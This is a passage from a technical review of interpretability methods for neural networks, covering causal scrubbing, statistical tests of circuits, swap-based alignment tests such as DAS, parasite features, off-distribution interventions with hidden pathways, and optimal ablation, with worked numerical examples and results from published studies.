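- Two parts of the model may have errors that tend to occur together. Drawing their activations from separate inputs breaks this link and can make the model more accurate than it should be.
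- The replacements may help on some inputs and hurt on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples in which these changes cancel out and a wrong account recovers the full average loss.

Comparing the loss on each input separately reveals gains and losses that would otherwise cancel out. To address left-out components and linked errors, Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the account wherever this changes the score most. If leaving out a mechanism has inflated the score, the adversary can expose this by adding the mechanism back. Neither remedy distinguishes between two features that always occur together, because the features allow exactly the same replacements.

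The method also takes a lot of computation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) explains that the method treats each path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially. The method needs suitable inputs too, and a second text with the same names in the same places may not exist.

One of the method's developers later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. The developer also thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Another researcher replied that some explanations of small models, such as those trained on modular arithmetic, had held up well.

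More recent work supports the view that causal scrubbing is a hard standard to meet. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with few connections so that their circuits are easier to read, and even these circuits are not fully faithful by that standard. The researchers instead used mean ablation, arguing that unusual activations should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than they help. They also checked that removing the circuit destroys performance. These tests give reasonable evidence that they found the right parts, but don't test what each part represents.

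### Testing circuits as statistical hypotheses

Even without testing what each part represents, researchers need to know whether a circuit's score could be due to chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. The test allows anything between 40% and 60%.
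- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, performance on an input should have no statistical relation to how well the full model did on it.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers added. The test looks for connections that fail to beat 90% of these added ones.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from models that researchers had built to contain a known circuit, and the other four came from trained models:

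| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming variables in code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

Both circuits from GPT-2 small, the indirect object and later-year circuits, failed every test. Removing about 20% of the connections from the indirect object circuit, or about 50% from the later-year circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

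Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. The null hypothesis of each test is that the circuit is ideal, so a test with too little data will tend to pass bad circuits. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests wrongly pass a circuit.

They also designed two easier tests that compare a circuit with 100 random ones. On these tests, the GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. An account can evidently be far better than chance and still leave out or misplace much of the mechanism.

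In the necessity comparison, removing either GPT-2 circuit oddly did more damage than removing the whole model. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with those from a similar prompt with key words changed, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

Comparison with random components has since become a standard recommendation. MIB includes random circuits as a baseline, and Barez and colleagues advise comparing both necessity and sufficiency with random sets of the same size. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets three conditions for claims about a single head. First, researchers must check that they removed the intended head, which is easy to get wrong because the model mixes the outputs of its heads. Second, the measure must be able to rise or fall, since accuracy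 stuck at 0% or 100% can hide a real effect. Third, the effect must exceed that of matched control heads on data not used to choose the head. Even if none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads mattered, the one with the largest measured drop would probably look important on the data used to pick it.

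## Can a wrong account still pass a swap test?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the account's. It depends on the alignment map as well as on the account. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the map only rotates a layer's axes before each swap. If researchers allow more powerful maps, the map itself can perform computation that the account attributes to the model, and a wrong account can then score 100%.

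### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study maps that can do anything as long as they are reversible. Such a map turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. The researcher swaps some of these numbers, and the reverse map turns the result back into activations. The main theorem makes five assumptions:

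- Someone could list the possible inputs as first, second, third and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
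- The network and the algorithm both give the right answers on the task.

Under these assumptions, there is always a map for which every swap gives the result the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. They also found that no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activations in a small trained network. The third assumption can fail for models with very large vocabularies, though this seems to be rare in practice.

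The model that adds three numbers shows how the proof works. Suppose the base is (2, 3, 4) and the source is (1, 7, 5). If the model adds a and b first, swapping that sum should give 8 + 4 = 12. A rival account, in which the model adds b and c first, predicts 2 + 12 = 14 when b + c is swapped. A map for the rival account works like this:

1. It recodes the activations so that each of the new numbers identifies the whole input by itself. The number that supposedly stands for b + c therefore also reveals that the source was (1, 7, 5).
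2. After the swap, one number comes from the source and the others come from the base. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map can send it anywhere.
3. The mixture identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out the rival account's answer. The map sends it to an unused activation that makes the network output 14.

Many different activations produce each answer, so the map always has unused ones available. A different map would make the network output 12, so both accounts can score 100% regardless of how the network adds. The map is in effect a lookup table of the account's predictions, and it works as long as the network can output them.

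Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that it would work on new ones.

### Perfect scores in untrained models

To test whether maps like this can be learned, Sutter and colleagues used the indirect object task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their account has one variable, the order of the names. In "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the order is ABAB and the answer is the second name, "Mary". If the researcher swaps in the order from an ABBA sentence, the model should output "John".

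The alignment maps were small reversible neural networks, and the researchers scored them on swaps not used for training. At the middle layer, IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. These models had learned nothing, so they could not have been following the account. But their activations still contained the input, so a map could compute the order of the names from it and write activations that produced the predicted answer.

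The map needed to be less complex as training went on. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000:

| Alignment map | IIA in this model |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Near 100% throughout, even before training |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Mostly near 100%, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Reached 100% later in training |
| Linear | Approached 100% only in the fully trained model |

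Training evidently makes the order of the names easier to extract and change. The linear map's score also followed the model's own accuracy fairly closely. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that this means the model stores the order linearly, but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may itself have learned part of the task.

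They also repeated the DAS experiment on the small network that checks whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With linear maps, IIA for the accounts based on comparing pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally be evidence about where the network uses those comparisons. Nonlinear maps removed that evidence by bringing IIA close to perfect in all three layers. The most complex map reached over 80% even on an untrained network.

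Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, but those who allow any map can make every algorithm fit. They have no principled rule for choosing a point in between.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that wrong accounts can pass even when the test uses only linear maps. This restriction prevents the map from working as a lookup table, because a linear map has to treat all activations in the same way, but it also means that the test will miss some variables.

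One thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly matches verbs to subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections leaves the model's behavior unchanged. An absurd account of this model is that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The model also has a direction for grammatical number, and it uses a plural verb when the value along this direction is above 0. A rotation can pick out the diagonal halfway between the gender neuron and the number direction. Swapping along that diagonal has the following effect:

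| | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source, "woman" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The two inputs differ by 2 in gender and have the same number value. The swap splits this difference evenly, and adding 1 to each value is enough to make the verb plural. Swapping from "man" into "woman" lowers both values by 1, so the verb stays singular. Both results match the absurd account, even though the gender neuron affects nothing in the model.

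A wrong account can pass a swap test through a *parasite feature*, in which the alignment map combines a direction that separates the inputs by some concept with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. The model may use the steering direction all the time, whereas a related illusion relies on a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

### When linear maps find them

Swapping one coordinate under any reversible linear map has the form

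new activation = base + [r · (source − base)] w

where r is the direction along which the map reads the difference between the inputs, and w is the direction in which it writes the change. In a rotation, r and w are the same direction. A general linear map can read along one direction and write mostly along another, and it can also amplify the change.

The amplification has to be strong enough that swaps between the two groups of inputs change the output, but weak enough that swaps within a group don't. Suppose the groups are at least 2 apart along the separating direction, and inputs in the same group differ by at most 0.2. Along the steering direction, the output thresholds are at −1 and 1, and the activations lie up to 3 from zero but never within 0.5 of a threshold. The map must then multiply the difference by more than (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and less than 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and any factor in between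 works.

A rotation cannot amplify the difference. The sufficient condition that Sutter and colleagues prove for rotations requires the groups in this example to be more than 8 apart, and it also limits how much the inputs in each group may vary. Rotations are therefore safer than general linear maps, but a wrong account can still pass the test with a rotation.

### Gender agreement and the carried one

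Sutter and colleagues tested the gender account on real models, without adding any neurons. They compared ordinary rotations with a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activation and then applies a linear step to just two of the new coordinates. The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a swap raises the odds of the predicted verb form. These are the scores at the best layer:

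| Model | Rotation | Rotation and linear step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |

In Qwen2, the more flexible map raised the odds about 17-fold, and the rotation raised them 8-fold. In GPT-2 medium, both maps raised them about 12-fold, so restricting the map to rotations didn't help there. For comparison, real subject-verb agreement scored 4.3 in Pythia-1B, which is about a 74-fold increase in the odds.

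However, checking the model's ordinary outputs is enough to rule out the gender account without a swap. The account wrongly predicts that the model will continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The same kind of check would also rule out the claim that an untrained model identifies indirect objects.

The account that a model carries a one in two-digit addition is more worrying, because it predicts ordinary sums correctly. If the account is right, replacing a carried one with a zero should lower the answer by 10. In the MIB benchmark, rotations scored poorly on this swap in Llama-3.1-8B. With the extra linear step, the swaps worked well, and this could have been mistaken for the discovery of a carry variable that rotations had missed.

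Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that it was a parasite feature:

- They trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by some other number, from 1 to 9, instead of 10. Every one of these maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time.
- Removing the two coordinates from the model lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at 99.1% on average.
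- When they moved activations around the plane formed by the two coordinates, one diagonal separated sums with and without a carry, while the answer changed along the other. For real subject-verb agreement, a single direction did both jobs.

The first reason is the most convincing. If the map had found a variable that adds 10 to the answer, it would be surprising for the same method to work just as well for adding 7. The second is weaker because other parts of the model may compensate for what the researchers removed. Despite this evidence, Llama could still store a carry variable in a nonlinear form.

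The definition of a parasite feature also depends on judgement, because it requires two directions to be "causally independent", a term Sutter and colleagues define only informally. Independence is easy to accept for gender and verb number, which are unrelated in English, but harder to establish for two quantities that are both used in addition.

### More than one account can fit

Even if researchers could exclude absurd accounts, a high score would not single out one account. Méloux and colleagues (2025) call this problem *non-identifiability* in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Sutter and colleagues summarise that paper's results as showing that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several parts of it.

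A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a network has to decide whether two bits differ. At one layer it stores the bits as h1 and h2, and it compares them later. Consider two accounts of this layer:

- In account A, the layer holds the two bits.
- In account B, the layer already holds the answer, d, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. It also holds the second bit.

Account A passes every swap without any recoding. For account B, the researcher uses a map that turns (h1, h2) into (d, h2), which is reversible because d and h2 together determine h1. If (h1, h2) is (1, 0) in the base and (1, 1) in the source, swapping in the source's d gives (d, h2) = (0, 0). The reverse map turns this into h1 = 0 and h2 = 0, and the network outputs that the bits match, as account B predicts.

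The same thing happens for every other pair, so both accounts have an IIA of 100%. But they differ on whether the network has compared the bits by this layer. It has not, and account B passes only because the map itself compares the bits.

### Which changes of coordinates preserve an account

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses the same recoding of two bits to show how a change of coordinates can spoil an account. An intervention that sets h1 to 0 in the original coordinates copies the second coordinate into the first in the new ones, so it no longer sets a variable to a fixed value.

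A concept can take up a block of several coordinates. Some methods have *block identifiability*: under certain assumptions, they recover each block as a whole but leave its internal coordinates undetermined. Two researchers could therefore find the same blocks and describe their contents differently. Would an intervention on a block mean the same thing to both?

Zaghw and colleagues prove that an account that passes a swap test under one description also passes under another if the two descriptions differ only by reversible changes inside each block and a reordering of the coordinates, provided researchers track which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other reversible change makes at least one possible account built on those blocks fail.

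Some accounts survive even when a change mixes the blocks. Suppose four bits are split into two blocks of two, and an account uses only whether the bits in each block differ. Flipping both bits in the first block whenever the third bit is 1 mixes the blocks, but it doesn't change whether the first two bits differ.

These results suggest that researchers should swap whole blocks rather than single coordinates. They also show that a change of coordinates can be arbitrarily nonlinear within a block and still preserve an account's meaning, as long as it doesn't mix in information from other blocks.

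But the theorem assumes that an account already fits one set of blocks, and shows when that fit carries over to another description. A researcher cannot use it to check whether the first fit was spurious. The theorem also restricts little if the whole layer counts as one block, because it then allows every reversible map of the layer.

### Running the same search on an untrained model

The simplest control is to repeat the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. If the account scores as well on that copy, its score on the trained model is not evidence that the model learned the algorithm. The 8-layer maps on the indirect object task fail this control, but the original DAS result passed it in small networks.

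The gap between the two scores is hard to interpret as a measure of faithfulness. The two smallest Pythia models tested never learned the task, and their IIA was lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training may have made the input information harder for the map to extract.

An untrained model is also a poor control for parasite features. A parasite feature depends on a direction that reliably steers the output, such as one that makes verbs plural, and a random network probably has no such direction that a linear map can use. Parasite features and real ones would then both score much higher in the trained model than in the untrained one, so the comparison would not distinguish them.

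### Testing a wrong algorithm as a rival

Another control is to fit an account that is known or strongly suspected to be wrong. If it scores as well as the favoured account, the score doesn't support one over the other. The maps that made a carry add any number from 1 to 9 are a good example, because they used the same inputs and the same kind of map as the original account and changed only the effect on the answer.

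When a wrong account fails the test, the result can be misleading. In the equality network, IIA for the account in which the network stores the first object's identity stayed at around 50%, even with nonlinear maps. The accounts based on comparing pairs scored close to 100%, so the control seemed to favour them. But when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 swaps, the wrong account scored over 99% on those same swaps. With 1.28 million training swaps, it scored no higher than 55%. The network still contained the information about the first object, but the map apparently wasn't powerful enough to use it on that many swaps.

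The failure still reveals something about the network. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs that did not. In the raw input, they were only about twice as close. The network has therefore made the comparisons easy to read and the identity of the first object hard to separate out. These distances, not the swap score, provide some evidence for the favoured account.

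A rival account should be about as easy for the map to fit as the favoured account. For example, an account with one yes/no variable has an unfair advantage over one whose variable is a list of four numbers, because it is easier to fit.

### Testing new kinds of swap

With a flexible map, a wrong account can still pass a test on new pairs of inputs, since the untrained Pythia models scored 100% on them. Inputs with new content are a harder test. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, because the map had learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for their order.

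A parasite feature can pass this test. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B short reviews and trained a map so that the topic, food or entertainment, controlled whether the model called the review positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data, swapping the topic made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other. The direction that separates food from entertainment also works for new words, so testing on them does not expose the false connection.

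Swaps between tasks are a stronger test than swaps within one task. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions about months into addition problems, the model output sums that matched the copied activations. A false connection that works only for months would be unlikely to produce this result. A failed swap is less informative, because a model may use a variable in one task but not in another.

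*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) makes a similar distinction for causal models in general, separating accounts that hold under one set of background conditions from those that hold under a chosen range or under all of them. Testing every condition is infeasible, so the paper requires an account to hold across a stated range. Researchers who use swap tests could likewise state which names, templates and tasks their score covers.

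### Limiting the map's complexity

Limiting a map's complexity rules out maps that work as lookup tables and, as the Pythia results show, can separate trained models from untrained ones, but it doesn't rule out parasite features. The map that seemed to find a carry in Llama differed from a rotation only by a linear step on two coordinates, and in GPT-2 medium a rotation was enough to make gender control the verb.

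With this limit, a low score may mean either that the account is wrong or that the map is too simple to find a real variable. Researchers who used probes faced the same choice between powerful and simple ones. They tested probes on arbitrary labels and measured the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but Sutter and colleagues note that they never settled the question.

Researchers can avoid choosing a single limit on the map's complexity by reporting IIA at several levels, for both the trained and the untrained model. If a simple map works only after training, the model has at least learned to make the variable easy to extract and change. Establishing whether the model itself uses that variable requires further checks, like the ones that cast doubt on the carried 1.

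## Do interventions push the model into states it never reaches by itself?

When researchers swap part of an activation, they usually assume the model could have reached the resulting state on some ordinary input. If no ordinary input produces that state, it is *off-distribution*, and the model's response may show only how the model handles unfamiliar states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often produce such states, and asked when this matters.

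### How two natural activations make an unnatural one

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the activations for ordinary inputs fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. One input's activation is (r, 0) and another's is (0, r). If a researcher copies the first neuron's value from the first input into the run on the second, the activation becomes (r, r). Each value is ordinary by itself, but the combined point lies r√2 from the origin, about 41% beyond the edge of the disc.

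This happens because one neuron takes an extreme value only when the other has a middling one, and the swap doesn't preserve that relationship. Grant and colleagues prove that, among shapes without dents or holes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes avoids the problem entirely. Learning a rotation first, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, wouldn't help here, because rotating a disc doesn't change its shape.

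### How far common methods move activations

Grant and colleagues measured the effect for three methods:

- *Mean-difference patching* takes the average activations for two groups of inputs and adds the difference between them to an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces an activation with its reconstruction.
- *Boundless DAS* is a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to swap.

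They tested the first two on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the third on a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama. Each altered activation was supposed to imitate a natural counterpart.

They compared the two sets using the *earth mover's distance*, which pairs up the points so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. If the natural activations were at 0 and 1 on a line and the altered ones at 0 and 3, the best pairing would give distances of 0 and 2, so the earth mover's distance would be their average, 1. Two samples of natural activations also differ a little, and the distance between them served as a baseline. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural activations was larger than this baseline.

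The distance includes every direction in the activation, even those the model doesn't use, so this result doesn't show that conclusions based on these methods are wrong. Larger edits, such as multiplying a feature by up to 15, may well move activations further from their natural range.

Some researchers now report such checks for their own experiments. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that its interventions on Gemma 3 left activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, and lengths within 10% of them. But 95% of pairs of natural activations from different trials had a similarity of at least 0.997, so this measure is poor at detecting unusual combinations of values. Stronger evidence comes from a neighbouring position, where the interventions moved activations about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. This is evidence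 against general disruption as the cause, but not against a hidden pathway at the first position.

### When an unnatural state is harmless

A change that doesn't affect the rest of the model is harmless to many claims. If the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons' activations, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second has no effect on anything that follows. The change would still matter to a claim about what either neuron contributes separately.

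An unnatural combination can also be harmless if it stays on the same side of a decision boundary. Suppose feature b is 0.2 when feature a is low and 3 when a is high, and the model uses only the sign of b. Copying b from a low-a input into a high-a input creates a pair that never occurs naturally. But both values of b are positive, so the output stays the same, and the swap correctly shows that the difference between 0.2 and 3 has no effect.

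Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from pushing a model into states it never reaches by itself depends on what the researcher is claiming. Whether an edit uses the model's normal mechanism matters for explaining the model but may not matter for controlling it.

### A hidden pathway in a small network

*Pernicious* divergence can occur when an intervention activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output in the altered state. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show this. It takes an activation (a, b, c, d) and computes three units:

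u1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network outputs class A if the sum of the units is above 0, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. Subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this to each B activation:

| | Activation | u1 | u2 | u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
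| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches make the network output A. But the first does so only through u3, which is inactive on all four natural activations. The second produces exactly the same unit values as the first natural A, even though its input is also unnatural. An analyst who looked only at the outputs would count both patches as evidence about how the network recognizes A.

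Grant and colleagues point out that moving the patched activations to the nearest mixture of natural A activations removes the effect, and they take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. The nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A activations, and the network gives that a score of 0 as well.

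An intervention can also cause a *dormant change*, which affects behaviour only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C and a context number that favours it. Ordinarily, the network outputs C only when the context number exceeds 1.25. After the first patch, u3 adds to the score for C, so a context number of 0.75 is enough. Tests that use only lower context numbers would miss this change, and nobody can test every context.

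### The subspace illusion

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a way for swaps along a single direction to activate a hidden pathway. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output:

(h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x),  y = 2 × h2 + h3

The neuron h3 carries x to the output. The neuron h1 also holds x but has no connection to the output, while h2 could change the output but is 0 for every input. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and a researcher replaces the base's component along the diagonal halfway between h1 and h2 with the source's. The two inputs differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, so the swap adds 2 to each neuron. The hidden activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped h3.

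The swap therefore succeeds along a direction the network never uses to carry the signal. This direction is like a parasite feature, except that the half that affects the output is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes the position of the repeated name, first in the layer 8 MLP and then in the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Earlier work had found that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to the task. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside it are disconnected from the output, because its final step compresses 3,072 numbers into 768.

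They measured how far each swap reduced the logit difference. A fall of 100% leaves the two names level, and a larger one favours the wrong name:

| What the researchers swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
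| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that the heads copying the name ignore when they decide where to attend.

Most of the effect in the MLP depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Swapping the whole MLP activation, which contains that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, the researchers found a direction with a stronger effect, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs between two components that pass a signal through the residual stream.

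### What Wu and colleagues dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations will usually vary along some disconnected directions, so a good direction may have a disconnected part too.

Wu and colleagues use the example of h3 in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Because the output depends only on 2 × h2 + h3, part of the h3 direction counts as disconnected. When they remove that part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8. The effect is 80% smaller, so the test would wrongly reject h3.

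This calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as in an ordinary swap along a direction, restores the full effect, so h3 passes, but so does the diagonal between h1 and h2. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h3. Either way, the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that losing the effect is not enough to identify an illusion.

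They also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction without changing the model's answer. For example, it falls by about half when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already defended this measure in their original paper, arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

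A second experiment, on facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this training may produce a direction that only returns the source's answer.

Both groups find a direction for the name's position in the residual stream after layer 8, with similar success rates (74.8% and about 70%), and both find that interventions in the MLP flip few answers. They disagree about whether the MLP direction is a mistake or a real fact about the network's geometry.

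Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the copying network's axes makes the bad direction look like the good one. The MLP might also contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that this happens in every MLP where such a direction exists. The results with the whole activation and the random weights favour their view that GPT-2 only appears to use this MLP to pass on the name's position. Changing the direction can still affect the answer, and that effect is real.

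### Can anyone tell harmful from harmless cases?

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they did not produce a "principled, reliable method for classifying harmful divergence". One tool, *reward-lens* (2026), flags activations far from the natural average and labels them pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect. But a researcher would also expect a large effect from swapping a part that the model uses.

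In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested possible methods by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every prompt in the test set. Running each intervention with the pathways enabled and then disabled shows which successes depend on them.

Distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether a successful intervention had used a hidden pathway. Two standard distance measures identified these cases with an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", successes through hidden pathways were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can switch the model's choice through a hidden pathway, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one.

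Their own method records the range of each neuron later in the network on natural prompts with the same output. It then forces the neurons back into those ranges after the intervention and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. In the small network above, the first patch would fail this test because u3 would be set back to 0, while the second would pass.

The method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural, as in the disc example, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations scored between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these cases, but only 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task.

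In the original models, with no added pathways, standard interventions seemed to rely on out-of-range neurons in at most 0.8% of their successes for any method and task. DAS was the exception when the researchers barred it from the layer's main directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement then relied on out-of-range neurons.

These low rates are only partly reassuring, because the same check detected at most 2.6% of the added pathways that kept every neuron in range. The interventions also acted on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions, so the results don't show how common illusions are inside MLPs.

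### Training swaps to stay close to natural activations

One remedy is to penalize unnatural states while DAS is learning which directions to swap. Grant and colleagues use the *counterfactual latent loss*. Suppose an account says that a model adds a and b before c, and a swap should produce a state with a + b = 8 and c = 4. Inputs such as (3, 5, 4) and (6, 2, 4) already have those values. The method averages the activations for such inputs and penalizes the swapped activation for differing from the average:

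penalty = ½ × (distance from the average)² − ½ × (cosine similarity to the average)

In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty brought swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On an artificial ten-class task, a version applied only to the causal directions cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%.

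That version also generalized better to new classes. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variation in IIA on those classes, but the effect was modest. IIA was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance.

The penalty discourages harmless changes as well as harmful ones. Its target is an average, which may itself be a state the model never reaches on its own. It also uses the account under test to determine which inputs have the same values.

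Liu and Chen instead penalized unnatural activity later in the network. In GPT-2 small, at least 98.5% of ordinary DAS's successes on the pronoun task used the added pathways when individual neurons went out of range. The penalty cut this to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes still used added pathways. A penalty can therefore steer the search towards the normal mechanism, but it can't make the results trustworthy if the search excludes the directions that mechanism uses.

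### Choosing a better replacement value

Ablations raise the same problem, because isolating a circuit changes the context in which its parts normally work. Replacing activations with resampled ones seems safer than using zeros or random noise, but even a value that the model produces naturally may conflict with the rest of the activations, as in the disc example.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways ablation can hurt performance. *Deletion* removes information the model needs, and this is the effect the researcher wants to measure. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, so the model may treat the input as a different one or receive contradictory signals.

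Their method, *optimal ablation*, replaces a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss between the ablated model's output and the original's

The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular input. By definition, it does no more damage on average than zero, mean or resample ablation. Any extra damage from those methods must come from spoofing.

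The extra damage was large on the indirect object task. For the median component in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Resampling therefore did more damage than mean ablation, even though it used values the model produces by itself.

Optimal ablation also distinguished important layers from unimportant ones more clearly than noise did when Li and Janson looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL that recall facts. They hid the subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower, and then restored five attention layers at a time at the last word. When they hid the subject with noise, the best group recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and groups in an apparently unimportant middle stretch recovered 7.0% on average. With optimal ablation, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%.

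Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value may convey some information to the model. The best constant may also be a value the component never produces. If a component outputs only −1 or 1, for example, the least damaging constant might be 0. Optimal ablation is a good way to estimate how much a model depends on a component's information, but it doesn't guarantee that the ablated model computes its answer in the normal way.

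## Do the measures pick out the right mechanism when it is known?

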